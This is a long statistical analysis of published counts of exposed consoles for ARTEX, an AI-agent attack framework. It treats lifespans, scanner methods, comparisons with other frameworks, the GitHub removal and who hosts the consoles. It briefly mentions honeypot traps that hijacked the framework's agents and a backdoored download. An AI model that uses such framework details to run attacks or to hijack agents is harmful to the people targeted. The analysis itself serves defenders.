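3. At day 20, do the same. Two consoles have a recorded lifespan of at least 20 days (C and E), and one of them outlasted day 20. The chance of getting past day 20, for a console that has reached it, is 1/2.
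4. Multiply the two. The estimated chance of surviving past day 20 is 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%.
5. Find the first day on which the estimate drops to half or below. That is day 20, so the estimated median is 20 days.

The estimate matches the true median exactly only because the example uses convenient numbers. With thousands of consoles, it would usually come close, provided that consoles installed late in the window last about as long as those installed early. That might not be true of ARTEX, because someone who installed it in November out of curiosity may have lost interest sooner than someone who was using it for attacks in September.

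The Hacker News does not mention any correction for censoring, and its 8-day figure appears to be the uncorrected median of the recorded lifespans. If so, the typical console in the data lasted longer than 8 days. Calculating a corrected median would require the dates for each console.

The number of consoles online in the final week also shows that many lasted much longer than the median. If every console ran for exactly 8 days, only those started during that week or in the 8 days before it would have been online, a span of 15 days. At about 162 new consoles a day, that makes roughly 2,400, but the researchers found 4,200. Most of the difference must come from consoles that had been running for weeks, which build up because they disappear slowly. A defender who looks at the consoles online on a given day will therefore find a larger share of long-lived ones than the median suggests.

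### ARTEX compared with other frameworks

The researchers used the same icon method over the same period to count other frameworks. The Hacker News concludes that ARTEX is the most widely deployed "by a wide margin", even though it is the newest. The article names four other frameworks that follow the same pattern:

- PentAGI is the open-source framework that Cisco Talos and the Shadowserver Foundation also counted.
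- CyberStrikeAI is an AI penetration testing tool. The security company ThreatBook discontinued it after attackers abused it, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), but independent forks remain available.
- Cairn takes a target and an objective and coordinates AI agents that search for weaknesses and try to break in. ARTEX borrows from it, a debt that Wilson (2026), in *Solo Pod*, discusses.
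- HexStrike AI lets a language model run a large collection of existing security tools.

The article's text gives no figure for the margin, but separate counts indicate its rough size. In the final week, 4,200 ARTEX consoles were online, about six times the 700-odd PentAGI instances that Cisco Talos found. The Shadowserver Foundation's figures for PentAGI were lower still. These counts used different methods on different days, but the methods alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

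There is less evidence on Cairn. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), published by the security company NorForge on October 19, identified more than 20 exposed Cairn panels, or consoles, as probably malicious. It also found "a considerable number" of apparently legitimate red-team operations. A fair comparison with ARTEX would count these too, because the ARTEX total includes researchers and red teams. Cairn's total would be close to ARTEX's only if there were thousands of these operations.

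PentAGI and Cairn were already online before the window opened on June 1, and The Hacker News acknowledges that their totals are too low as a result. The totals leave out consoles that disappeared before that date. A PentAGI console that ran from May to July is counted, but its recorded lifespan is too short. ARTEX's entire public history falls inside the window.

This could affect a claim about which framework has had the most installations since its release. It has little bearing on which is most widespread now, because consoles that disappeared in May are no longer in use. ARTEX's lead is more striking because it had less time than the older frameworks to accumulate addresses within the window.

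Frequent server changes raise a framework's cumulative total, since each move adds an address. Comparing how many consoles each framework had online in the same week would largely remove this effect, but The Hacker News gives that figure in its text only for ARTEX.

The icon method may also work better for some frameworks than others. It caught ARTEX's renamed forks, but it would miss any forks of CyberStrikeAI that have a new icon. HexStrike AI may have no icon to find, because a server that only passes commands between a language model and security tools doesn't need a web page. If so, a low total for HexStrike AI would show little about how many people use it.

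The largest uncertainty is how many installations of each framework are hidden from the internet. The icon search finds only exposed installations, but "most widely deployed" is a claim about all of them. If half of all ARTEX installations were exposed, the 4,200 visible in the final week would imply 8,400 in total. PentAGI, with 700 visible, would have the same total if only about 8% of its installations were exposed. Such a low share is possible for a program that security testers mostly run on their own laptops or inside a company network. A framework that accepts outside connections by default will also have many more exposed consoles than one that accepts connections only from the same machine, even if equal numbers of people use them. ARTEX clearly has the most exposed consoles of the frameworks that researchers have measured, but its lead in total use could be much smaller.

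## Why the published counts differ

Between November 5 and December 4, 2026, published counts of exposed ARTEX consoles ranged from about 815 to 8,427. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the teams counted and over what period, though they also used different fingerprints.

| Team | Count | Date in 2026 | Fingerprint | Unit | Type of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 1,465 | November 3 and 4 | Page title plus Next.js files | Host | Snapshot |
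| Censys, without two uniform blocks | about 815 | November 3 and 4 | Page title plus Next.js files | Distinct-looking deployment | Snapshot |
| Hunt.io | about 1,300 | November | Page title | Host | Probably snapshot |
| Researchers linked to Intezer | 8,427 | June 1 to November 24 | Favicon | IP address | Cumulative |
| Researchers linked to Intezer | about 4,200 | Final week of that period | Favicon | IP address | Cumulative over one week |

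Alum compared the Censys and Hunt.io figures in early November and called the difference "a method artifact, not a contradiction". That is fair for those two counts, which date from about the same time. The December count is several times larger mainly because it covers almost six months.

### Addresses, hosts, deployments and operators

A scanner records addresses, but most readers want to know the number of deployments (separate installations of ARTEX) or operators. There is no fixed ratio for converting an address count into either of these.

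Censys keeps one host record for each IP address, as Durumeric and colleagues explain, so its 1,465 hosts are in effect 1,465 addresses. A rented server with three addresses can appear as three hosts.

One deployment probably becomes several addresses most often when its operator moves it to a new server. Suppose an operator sets up a console on October 9, the first day after ARTEX's removal from GitHub, and moves it every 8 days. By November 24, the console has moved five times and occupied six addresses. If every operator had done this, the 7,596 addresses that first appeared after the removal would have belonged to only about 1,270 operators.

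Content delivery networks serve a website from many machines around the world, so one site can appear at many addresses even if it hasn't moved. Censys once listed websites under each address that served them, and Durumeric and colleagues write that this made the records for each site grow endlessly. Censys now keeps a separate record for each named site.

Shared servers, shared proxies and reassigned addresses push the count the other way, and a whole team may use a single console.

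Counting each address once merges two consoles on the same server, but counting every open port separately creates a bigger problem by including many fake services. Durumeric and colleagues found machines that answer on more than 20 ports with nearly identical fake services. These machines are a tiny fraction of all hosts, yet in a scan of every port their fake services outnumber the real ones. Counting each address once limits how much one such machine can inflate the total.

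Totals for different frameworks can also overlap. Censys found 70 hosts that ran both ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, according to Poireault, so adding the two frameworks' totals counts those hosts twice.

### From 1,465 hosts to about 815 deployments

Censys reached the lower figure by setting aside two blocks of identically configured hosting, which held 493 and 157 hosts according to Alum.

The argument for treating the blocks separately is that the hosts within each one share features that have little to do with ARTEX. Every host in the larger block had the same arrangement of ports. Those in the smaller block shared a hosting control panel and a mail server, neither of which an ARTEX console needs. Hundreds of people setting up their own servers would be unlikely to make all the same choices. According to Alum, Censys's researchers concluded that someone was buying servers in bulk and installing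 ARTEX on them from a template.

Alternatively, a hosting company could sell servers with the control panel and mail software already installed, and many unconnected customers could then add ARTEX. In that case the uniform setup would come from the seller, and the block could contain many deployments. Installation times would help settle this. If the 157 consoles appeared within an hour, they almost certainly had one installer, but if they appeared over two months, they could have had many. Neither Alum nor Poireault reports these times.

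Subtracting 650 also treats the blocks as containing no deployments. The total is 817 if each block is a single deployment, and 1,465 again if every host in them is a separate one.

Even if the figure of 815 is correct, the number of operators could be lower or higher. An operator who rents five servers from five companies and sets up each by hand produces five hosts that look unrelated. The remaining hosts may therefore include many small groups that nobody has recognised, because a set of five is much harder to spot than two large blocks. Several people can also work from one console, which would make the number of operators higher. Poireault's phrase "distinct-looking deployments" is accurate, but nobody has established that these are "unique installations", as TechRadar calls them.

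Nobody has published the December count with the two blocks removed. They made up 44% of the Censys total, but there is no good reason to expect the same share of the December count. If the share were the same, removing them would reduce 8,427 to about 4,700. The share would be higher if the buyer replaced the bulk servers every week, because the cumulative count would include each new address. It would be lower if the blocks stayed unchanged from October to late November while other consoles appeared and disappeared.

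### Snapshots and cumulative counts

Suppose 100 consoles for Kettle, the imaginary program from the earlier examples, are running at all times. Each lasts exactly one week, and its operator then replaces it with one at a new address. A snapshot on any day finds 100 consoles. A cumulative count finds 100 after the first week, 200 after the second and 1,000 after the tenth, although Kettle has not become more popular. A cumulative count cannot fall, so it would stay at 1,000 even if every operator stopped using Kettle the next day.

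Censys's figure is close to a snapshot. According to Durumeric and colleagues, the company rechecks each service it finds by IP address at least once a day and deletes it 72 hours after it stops answering. Some of the 1,465 consoles may therefore have gone offline in the three days before the count. A console that moved to a new address on November 2 could have been counted at both addresses.

Other search engines keep old records for much longer, so a search that looks like a snapshot can return something closer to a cumulative count. In tests in 2024, Durumeric and colleagues checked whether services listed by five engines still existed:

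| Engine | Services it reported | Share still accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 794 million | 92% |
| Shodan | 810 million | 68% |
| Netlas | 877 million | 49% |
| Fofa | 3.1 billion | 20% |
| ZoomEye | 3.5 billion | 10% |

The comparison comes from Censys staff, who have a reason to favour their own product, but the engines' timestamps support it. The older an engine's records were, the fewer of them passed the check. Some ZoomEye records were more than three years old. A search for ARTEX would be less distorted because ARTEX has existed only since July, but an engine that never deleted records would still report every console it had ever found. Alum does not mention how long Hunt.io keeps its records, so the first table lists its count as only "probably" a snapshot.

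### How lifespan connects the two

If new consoles appear at a steady rate and old ones disappear just as fast, the number online stays level. It then follows from a simple rule, which queueing theorists call Little's law:

number online at one moment = new consoles per week × mean lifespan in weeks

In the Kettle example, 100 new consoles appear each week and each lasts one week, so 100 are online at any time. If each lasted three weeks, 300 would be online.

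About 1,130 new ARTEX consoles appeared each week after the removal. With a mean lifespan of 8 days, or 8/7 of a week, the rule gives

1,130 × 8/7 ≈ 1,290

This is close to Hunt.io's 1,300 and not far below Censys's 1,465, but it doesn't show that the three teams agree. The rule needs a mean, and the 8 days that The Hacker News reports is a median. The number of consoles online in the final week shows that the mean was much longer.

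About 4,200 consoles were online at some point in that week. Subtracting the week's 1,130 or so new arrivals leaves about 3,070 online when it began, and Little's law then gives the mean lifespan:

3,070 ÷ 1,130 ≈ 2.7 weeks, or about 19 days

A median of 8 days and a mean of 19 can both be right. For example, five consoles that last 2, 4, 8, 20 and 61 days have that median and mean, because the 61-day console raises the mean without changing the median. Censoring has also lowered the recorded median.

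The calculation's weakest assumption is that the number online had levelled off. The rate of new consoles rose about eightfold after the removal, but by the start of the final week it had been at that level for only 40 days. Consoles that would last two or three months had hardly begun to disappear, so the total was probably still rising. The mean of 19 days is therefore likely to be an underestimate.

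A rough correction is possible if the rate jumped to 1,130 a week on October 9 and every console is equally likely to disappear on any given day, however long it has been running. The mean lifespan must then be about 22 days for 4,200 consoles to show up in the final week.

Bulk installation also weakens the calculation, because when one person switches off a block of 493 servers, 493 lifespans end at once. One such shutdown in mid-November could have moved the mean by several days, and the mean would then be a poor guide to how other operators behave.

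### Why 1,465 and 8,427 can both be right

The same assumptions give an estimate of how many consoles were online when Censys looked, and so of how much of the gap is due to time:

| Step | Addresses |
|---|---|
| Cumulative count to November 24 | 8,427 |
| First seen after November 3 | about 3,390 |
| Already offline by November 3 | about 2,440 |
| Still online on November 3 | about 2,600 |
| Censys count on November 3 and 4 | 1,465 |

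The two totals differ by roughly 7,000 addresses, and the timing of the counts accounts for about 5,800 of them. When Censys made its count, nearly half of the 8,427 addresses had not yet appeared, or were not yet in Validin's records, and many others had already disappeared.

The 2,600 figure is probably too high. If new consoles appeared at the bottom of the reported range, 900 a week, until early November, it drops to about 2,100. The assumption about lifespans is also too simple, because it implies that about 900 consoles would have a recorded lifespan of 30 days or more, but the researchers found 1,458. With more long-lived consoles, the number online would have kept rising for longer, and fewer of the final week's consoles would have been online on November 3.

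That still leaves a difference of at least several hundred that time does not explain. Renamed consoles and decoys could account for part of it, because Censys searched by title and the December researchers searched by icon.

The counts also depend on how many services each scanner can find, especially on less common ports. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that Censys finds 98% of services on the ten busiest ports but 62% across all ports. Its background scan tries 100 random ports a day at each address, so a console that spends 8 days on an uncommon port has about a 1% chance of being found by that scan. Censys also uses statistical models to predict which other ports to try. About a quarter of the consoles in the December count were on ports other than the default.

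Slow scanners miss short-lived consoles even on common ports. In a test with 100 decoy servers, Censys took an average of 12 hours to find a new service and Shodan took 76 hours. A console that ran for two days would usually appear in Censys data and often be absent from Shodan's. Two teams could therefore search different engines for the same fingerprint on the same day and report different totals.

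None of these differences is extreme by the standards of internet scanning. Durumeric and colleagues report that Shodan listed 216,000 industrial controllers as running software called CODESYS, but they could confirm only 2,600. Shodan had searched one port for pages containing the words "operating" and "system", and a great many unrelated web servers return such pages.

### Figures that changed as others repeated them

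The FBI figure of more than 1,600 exposed "console instances" may well come from Censys too, since Greig links the research behind the advisory to the company's blog. The company could have repeated its search a few days later and found more. The two figures could also count different things, because a host with consoles on two ports has two instances. If about one host in eleven had a second console, 1,465 hosts and 1,600 instances could come from the same scan.

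TechRadar's article opens with "around 1,500 malicious instances", which rounds up 1,465 and adds the word "malicious". It later reports Censys's caution that not all of the instances are malicious. Censys also said that overall deployment was "likely higher" than its count, but a headline that gives only the number omits this qualification.

Two figures of about 4,200 are also easy to confuse. One is the Shadowserver Foundation's count of exposed frameworks of all kinds on November 23. The other is the December count's figure for ARTEX consoles alone over the week that ended on November 24. The figures measure different things, and their closeness is a coincidence. They are compatible if about 3,000 ARTEX consoles were online at any one moment.

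Lake (2026), in *ARTEX and AI Attack Tools*, published on Censys's site on November 12, argues that tools such as ARTEX expose the limits of secondhand threat intelligence and make first-party scanning essential. Censys sells first-party scan data, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion does fit the problem with these counts. A scanner's operator can look up which ports it tried and when each console last answered, which someone reading the count in a news story cannot do. The December researchers worked from Validin's records, so fully explaining what their count missed would require crawler details that Validin holds.

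### Estimating the consoles that nobody found

Two incomplete lists can sometimes reveal how much both have missed. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch carry a mark. For consoles, the formula is

estimated total = first list × second list ÷ number on both lists

Suppose one scanner finds 1,000 Kettle consoles, another finds 800 on the same day, and 400 appear on both lists. The first scanner therefore found half of the second scanner's consoles. If it also found half of all Kettle consoles, there are 2,000 in total. The two lists together contain 1,400 different consoles, which leaves about 600 that neither scanner found.

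The method depends on the two lists being independent, meaning that a console on the first list must be no more likely than any other to be on the second. Scanners rarely meet this condition, because a console that is easy for one to find is usually easy for the other.

Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 Kettle consoles use the default port, and each scanner finds 90% of those. The other 1,000 use unusual ports, and each scanner finds 10% of those. Each scanner's list then contains 900 + 100 = 1,000 consoles. On average, 810 default-port consoles and 10 others appear on both lists. The estimate is 1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 820, or about 1,220, which is far below the actual 2,000. The estimate can also be too high if one scanner visits mostly IP addresses and the other mostly domain names, because few consoles then appear on both lists.

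The tests by Durumeric and colleagues show that the independence assumption can fail badly. Censys found an estimated 62% of all services on the IPv4 internet. If Censys and Shodan had found services independently, Censys would have listed about 62% of Shodan's accurate entries, but it listed 96%. With that overlap and Censys's 730 million accurate entries, the formula gives a total of about 760 million services, far below the nearly 1.2 billion implied by 62% coverage.

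Both lists also have to describe the same set of consoles over the same period, so combining Censys's two-day list with the December count would not work. If all 1,465 Censys addresses were also among the 8,427, the formula would return 8,427. That is the number of addresses counted since June, far more than were running on any day in November. The result would also leave out every console behind a firewall.

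There is not yet enough data to do this calculation for ARTEX. The Hacker News does not report how many consoles on the December list also appear on any other list, and Alum's comparison of Censys and Hunt.io gives only totals. The overlap between the Shadowserver Foundation's scans and its honeypot records cannot be used instead, because it covers several frameworks and most machines that contact a honeypot have nothing to do with any of them. A better test would compare Censys's list for November 3 and 4 with the consoles that Validin saw on the same days. The companies would need to publish only the size of each list and the number of addresses on both, which would not reveal where any console is.

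## Whether the GitHub removal caused the growth

The headline over the December count claims only that new ARTEX consoles "showed up anyway" after the code came down. In the text, The Hacker News goes further. It writes that pulling the code was supposed to slow ARTEX down and that "the opposite happened", which would make the removal a cause of the growth. There are three different claims here, and each needs more evidence than the one before:

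- The removal did not stop the spread. This is true if people set up new consoles after October 8.
- The removal did not slow the spread. This is true if people set up at least as many consoles as they would have if the code had stayed on GitHub.
- The removal sped up the spread. This is true if people set up more consoles than they otherwise would have, and did so because of the removal.

The count is strong evidence that the removal did not stop the spread. Many of the 7,596 new addresses could belong to existing operators who moved to new servers, but moving a console does not increase the number online at one time. About 3,000 consoles were online when the final week began, while Validin had seen only 831 in the four months up to the removal. Even after subtracting about 650 for bulk installations like those Censys found, far more consoles were running in late November than could have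 been running in early October.

The other two claims depend on what would have happened without the removal. That can only be estimated, and the obvious starting point is the trend before October 8.

### Growth before October 8

ARTEX was already spreading quickly. Validin saw fewer than 10 new consoles a week in August, but an average of about 140 a week between September 1 and October 8. Very different trends could produce that average. The table shows three, each adding up to about 760 new consoles over those 38 days. The last two start at 10 a week.

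| Trend from September 1 | New consoles per week on October 8 | A week later, if the trend continued |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 140 | 140 |
| Rising by the same amount each day | 270 | 320 |
| Doubling every six and a half days | 580 | 1,200 |

If the rate had been constant or rising by the same amount each day, something happened around October 8 to push it up to between 900 and 1,300. If it had been doubling, it would have reached that range by mid-October anyway, and the question would be why it then stayed there until late November. The removal could be the reason, in which case it slowed the spread considerably. There may also have been fewer interested people left to start using ARTEX.

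The total of 831 early consoles is therefore consistent with the removal having sped up the spread, slowed it or made no difference. Knowing how fast the count grew in the last two or three weeks before October 8 would narrow this down, but the article's text gives no weekly figures for September or early October. The researchers could help by publishing the numbers behind their weekly chart, preferably as daily counts.

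Check Point's data suggest a smaller jump. *Inside ARTEX* (2026), which the company published on November 5, reports 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live. (The second figure may be the source of the FBI's "more than 1,600", since it is closer than Censys's 1,465.) At 900 new consoles a week, Validin would have recorded at least 4,400 by that date. If Check Point's total includes all 831 early consoles, about 1,730 appeared in the four weeks after the removal, or about 430 a week. That is three times the September average, whereas the December count implies eight times. But Check Point probably missed some of the early consoles too, in which case the true increase was more than threefold.

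### Other possible causes

Several other things happened in the same weeks, and each would have left a somewhat different pattern in the count.

| Possible cause | Start | Expected timing | Expected console language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adoption | July | A smooth rise with no break in October | Mostly Chinese |
| News that named ARTEX | October 7 | A jump that week and smaller ones after later reports | The languages of the coverage |
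| The removal | October 8 | A jump that week | Mostly Chinese, like the original's users |
| The English translation | October 8 | A jump in English consoles only | English |
| Government warnings | November 4 | A rise in November | Mostly English |
| Researchers studying ARTEX | Early October | Bursts after major reports | Mixed |

News of the attacks is the hardest cause to separate from the removal. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) reports that seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. Those disclosures could not have sent many people looking for ARTEX, because the public did not yet know which tool the attacker had used. CrowdStrike identified the tool from files on the attacker's servers and published its report only the day before the removal. Validin may take several days to find a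 new console, so even daily figures could not separate the effects of two events one day apart.

Some evidence suggests that publicity attracted new users. BushidoToken (2026), in *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools*, saw newer and smaller extortion groups trying tools like ARTEX amid heavy coverage, but did not see leading ransomware groups such as Akira and Qilin doing so. This fits with people learning about ARTEX from the news, although small groups may just be quicker to try anything new.

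The English translation appeared on the day of the removal, and it is the only possible cause whose maximum effect we can estimate from the console languages. Among consoles with a readable title, 80% had a Chinese interface, 19% an English one and about 1% a Korean one. If the same shares apply to all 8,427 consoles, about 1,600 were in English. Even if all of these appeared after October 8 and none would have existed without the translation, there would still be about 6,000 other new consoles, or roughly 890 a week, more than six times the September average. The translation probably added to the growth, but most of it came from something else.

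The interface languages are less useful for testing the other causes. They show which version someone installed, but a person who read about ARTEX in English could still have installed the Chinese one. The language shares also cover the whole period from June to November. A weekly breakdown would show whether the English share was still rising in late November.

Government warnings could not have started the rise, because the weekly rate had already been high for nearly a month when the first one came in early November. They may have helped keep it high.

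Researchers certainly installed ARTEX. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes at least 44 laboratory tests in which the security firm NebuSec set traps for the framework's agents. But a laboratory test does not need a console that strangers can reach, and many such installations would therefore be missing from the count. Researchers could account for most of the 7,596 only if thousands of them left consoles exposed or a few teams installed them in bulk. Their interest would also have had to last seven weeks, whereas one would expect most of the research to come soon after the first reports.

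Demand for this kind of tool was growing anyway. Google reported in September, before ARTEX was in the news, that some attackers were moving from asking chatbots for help to using agents. Ordinary adoption is therefore a plausible explanation, at least for the rise before October 8.

The removal could also have increased interest in the tool. People often copy something because they expect it to disappear, and news that an author has withdrawn a dangerous tool makes more people aware of it. GitHub records when a user creates a fork, so researchers could check for a rush of copying by comparing forks on October 8 with those on October 7, when CrowdStrike's report had come out but the code was still available. Without such evidence, the main reason to think the removal sped up the spread is that the growth came after it.

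### How the code stayed available

The removal affected one repository. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that it became unreachable around October 8 or 9. GitHub shows visitors the same "not found" page whether an owner has deleted a repository or made it private, so Autumn-27 may still have the code there. The forks survived, and anyone with a complete local copy could publish it again.

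Some of the people who kept copies developed them further. According to one fork's description, maintenance of the open-source version will continue. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 compiled (ready-to-run) samples and sorted them into 11 families of forks built on the same core. A paid edition, ARTEX PRO, also exists. Cisco Talos concluded that the open-source release and the continued availability of copies "almost certainly facilitated adoption" by different groups of attackers. That supports the view that the removal left the supply largely intact, but Talos did not estimate how many people would have installed ARTEX if the original had stayed up.

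According to YAC News, Autumn-27 published ARTEX on July 26 under the AGPL-3.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone copy, change and republish the code if they share their source code on the same terms. Autumn-27 can keep new code private but can't revoke this permission or order people who follow the terms to delete their copies of the old code. A paid edition that withheld its source code from customers could breach the licence, though nobody has established that ARTEX PRO does.

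### Forks, stars and downloads

By November 24 the English translation had more than 6,900 forks and nearly 18,500 stars. It attracted roughly ten times as many stars as the original had, in less time. These figures measure interest in the code rather than installations, because starring or forking a project does not start a console.

People may also fork a project for safekeeping, and users who had just seen the original disappear had a reason to keep their own copy. The translation had about 37 forks for every 100 stars, while CyberStrikeAI had about 18. Automated accounts could also have raised either figure.

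On November 20 the translation gained a new fork about every two minutes, according to The Hacker News. At that rate, it would gain 720 forks a day, nearly five times the average since October 8, and about 5,000 a week. Validin was finding no more than 1,300 new consoles a week in all languages. The number of new consoles did not jump in late November, as it should have if installations had followed forks. Some of those who forked the code may have installed it after the count ended, or on private machines.

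Downloads are a slightly better sign of use. YAC News describes a tampered, ready-made package of ARTEX that users downloaded about 9,000 times. It contained a backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to control the computer running it. Between November 2 and 4, only 62 exposed installations were running the package, or about one for every 145 downloads. This comparison exaggerates the gap between downloads and running copies, because one person can download a package many times, installations behind a firewall can't be seen from the internet, and others may have shut down before November. Even so, far fewer than 9,000 copies were running.

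### The distributors and GitHub

Several people were still distributing ARTEX on GitHub in late November. Cox (2026) writes that he asked them why and what they thought of requests to take it down, and the headline of his article, *I’m not going to remove the repository*, is one answer. The headline of his longer article, "The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere", is the usual justification for refusing, which is that deleting one more copy achieves nothing if the code is available in many places.

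That argument is strong for a determined attacker, who will find another copy, but weaker for everyone else. A popular, translated and maintained version saves people work. If its owner deleted it, some casual users would give up or settle for an outdated copy, and others would risk installing a tampered one. Every distributor can also use the argument to justify keeping a copy while the others do the same.

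GitHub's position on the ARTEX forks is unclear. Its rules, revised in 2021, allow people to publish security tools that are useful for both attack and defence, but prohibit using the site to directly support unlawful attacks. A fork of ARTEX could fall under either rule, depending on whether GitHub judges the program by its stated purpose or by what some of its users do.

GitHub can act against forks on a large scale. Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* describes a copyright complaint about four files in a program that unlocked the paid features of a gaming app. GitHub applied the complaint to the project's whole network of more than 100,000 repositories, whereas Autumn-27's deletion affected one repository. The difference is partly legal, because the gaming complaint alleged unauthorised copying and the ARTEX licence permits copying. Even if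 GitHub removed every ARTEX fork, copies would remain on other sites and private computers, though they would be harder to find.

### CyberStrikeAI as a comparison

A better test of the removal's effect would compare ARTEX with a similar framework whose code stayed up. CyberStrikeAI is a good candidate. The Hacker News reported that the Chinese security company ThreatBook acquired it in late September and did not withdraw the code until the end of November.

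The researchers who produced the December count also counted CyberStrikeAI consoles by icon. If the number of new CyberStrikeAI consoles had also risen about eightfold in October, the removal would be an unlikely explanation for ARTEX's rise, because CyberStrikeAI's code was still available. If the number had stayed level, the cause would have been something specific to ARTEX, which could be either the removal or the news coverage that named ARTEX. The comparison would also be imperfect if people who could no longer find ARTEX installed CyberStrikeAI instead.

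The available figures for other frameworks are mixed. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre said in late November that the number of AI agents accessible from the internet had "almost doubled" since October. This suggests a general rise, but ARTEX is so much larger than the other frameworks that it alone could account for most of the increase. The Shadowserver Foundation's scans showed exposed PentAGI instances falling by about half within a week in November, so interest in AI attack tools did not raise the count for every framework.

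ThreatBook's withdrawal provides a second test because it came almost two months after the first big reports on ARTEX and after attacks with CyberStrikeAI had already been in the news. A sudden jump in December would therefore be harder to attribute to initial publicity. The December count ended on November 24, so it doesn't cover the aftermath. The researchers could repeat it early in 2027 to check whether new CyberStrikeAI consoles became more or less common after November 30.

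The withdrawal was much like Autumn-27's. ThreatBook said it had permanently removed the project from GitHub and similar sites, and it warned users to question the safety of any forks. By October 10 the project already had more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars, and independent forks remained accessible after the announcement.

### Action against servers

Cobalt Strike is an example of what a longer campaign can achieve. Criminals have used illicit copies of this commercial penetration testing program for years. In 2023 its owner, Fortra, and Microsoft obtained a US court order that let them disrupt servers running such copies. In June 2024 Europol coordinated an operation in which investigators reported 690 IP addresses to hosting companies and other providers, which took 593 of them (86%) offline within the week. In March 2025 Fortra said that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use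 had fallen by 80% over two years.

Fortra has an interest in reporting a good result, and the 80% figure may include attackers who switched to other tools. The figure is still much stronger evidence of an effect than any available for ARTEX. Fortra and its partners spent two years shutting down running servers, while Autumn-27 removed one source of the code on one day and left every existing console online.

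The same approach would be harder with ARTEX. An illicit copy of Cobalt Strike infringes Fortra's copyright even if its operator has not attacked anyone, so a hosting company has a clear reason to shut it down. An ARTEX console is usually a licensed copy of free software, and its operator may be testing a client's network with permission. To shut one down, the company would need evidence of an attack or its own rule against such tools.

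A centrally run criminal service is easier to disrupt than ARTEX because its customers can all lose access at once, whereas each ARTEX operator runs a separate server. Tycoon 2FA, for example, was a phishing kit, a ready-made set of fake login pages, which its makers rented to other criminals. Elastic writes that at its peak, Tycoon 2FA accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked. In March 2026, Microsoft, Europol and their partners seized more than 300 of its domains.

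Many ARTEX operators share a language model provider, which can close their accounts. Vehent points out that this does not work against attackers who run downloadable models on their own machines. It remains an option against those who pay a provider for access, and unlike removing the code from GitHub, it can interrupt an installation that is already running.

### What the removal may have achieved

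The removal may still have slowed ARTEX down. If people would have set up 2,000 new consoles a week with the original online, and the removal cut this to 1,130, it prevented more than 40% of them. The December count is consistent with such a slowdown. The 2,000 is only an illustration, but it would be a cautious estimate if the rate had been doubling every week in early October.

The removal also ended official updates, which may matter more as time passes. ARTEX depends on outside language models and security tools, and changes to those can break an old version. It also has its own weaknesses. In laboratory tests, NebuSec used six traps to try to run its code inside the agent's container, the isolated environment where the agent works, and succeeded in 33 of 36 attempts. Fork developers can fix such problems, but many operators may go on using an old copy. Any benefit to defenders would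 probably appear over months, and the December count covers less than seven weeks after the removal.

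## Who runs the consoles and where they are hosted

A list of IP addresses is a good guide to which companies host the consoles but a very poor guide to who operates them. That makes it more useful for shutting down consoles, which requires finding the host, than for prosecution, which requires finding the operator.

News coverage of ARTEX often conflates the console's language, the operator's identity, the server's location and the victims' location. For example, a man in Brazil could install the Chinese version of ARTEX on a server he rents in Singapore and use it to break into a hospital in Poland. A scanner would record a Chinese-language console in Singapore, with no sign of the operator in Brazil or the hospital in Poland.

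| Question | Best evidence | Can an internet scan answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| What language is the interface in? | The console's page title | Yes, if the title is readable |
| Where is the server? | Records of which company holds the IP address | Roughly |
| Who is the operator? | Chat histories, payment records and server logs | Rarely |
| Where are the victims? | Victims' own logs, or files on the operator's server | Rarely |

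### Interface languages

Of the consoles in the December count with a readable title, 80% were in Chinese, 19% in English and about 1% in Korean. The Hacker News cautions that these shares reflect the language of the installed build, and that the operator may speak another language.

A console in Chinese may not be run by a Chinese speaker. The original console is in Chinese, and the popular English translation appeared only on October 8. Before then, most people who wanted ARTEX would have had to install the Chinese version, whatever language they spoke. They could read it by having their web browser translate the page, but the server would still send the Chinese title, so a crawler would record a Chinese console.

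The share of operators who read Chinese could therefore be well below 80%. Suppose that each operator runs one console and that 95% of those who read Chinese install the Chinese version. If *y* is the share of the other operators who install it too, then

share of operators who read Chinese = (0.80 − *y*) ÷ (0.95 − *y*)

| Other operators who install the Chinese version (*y*) | Operators who read Chinese |
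|---|---|
| 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 70% | 40% |

Nobody has measured *y*, but it is unlikely to have been as high as 70% once the English translation was available. If each operator runs one console, then most operators probably read Chinese.

Bulk installation makes that assumption doubtful. About 650 of the 1,465 hosts that Censys found in early November were in two blocks of identically configured servers, and one person may have chosen the language for hundreds of them. If the Censys hosts had the same language split as the December count, about 1,172 would run the Chinese version. If both blocks ran that version, removing them would leave about 522 Chinese consoles out of 815, or about 64%.

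The Hacker News does not report how many consoles lacked a readable title, which adds to the uncertainty. The Chinese share of all consoles could be from 72% to 82% if those without one made up a tenth of the total, or from 40% to 90% if they made up half.

Even an exact count of operators who read Chinese would not be a count of Chinese nationals, let alone of people working for the Chinese state. Millions of people in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia read Chinese. An attacker from elsewhere might also choose the Chinese version to mislead investigators, and it would not stand out because it is the most common one.

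The Korean consoles make up about 1 percent of the 8,427, or roughly 84 addresses. They are just as hard to interpret, because the page title is the same whoever runs them. Some may belong to South Korean security staff who wanted to study the tool after the attacks on their country's banks, and others to criminals who read Korean.

### Other tools on the same hosts

Censys looked for signs of intent by checking what else was running on the 1,465 hosts. Poireault reports the results:

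| What Censys found on the host | Hosts | Share of 1,465 |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool that Censys classes as a threat | 155 | 10.6% |
| CyberStrikeAI | 70 | 4.8% |
| Gateway or reseller software for language models | 43 | 2.9% |
| An open directory containing attack tools | 32 | 2.2% |

One host can fit several of these descriptions, so the figures cannot be added together.

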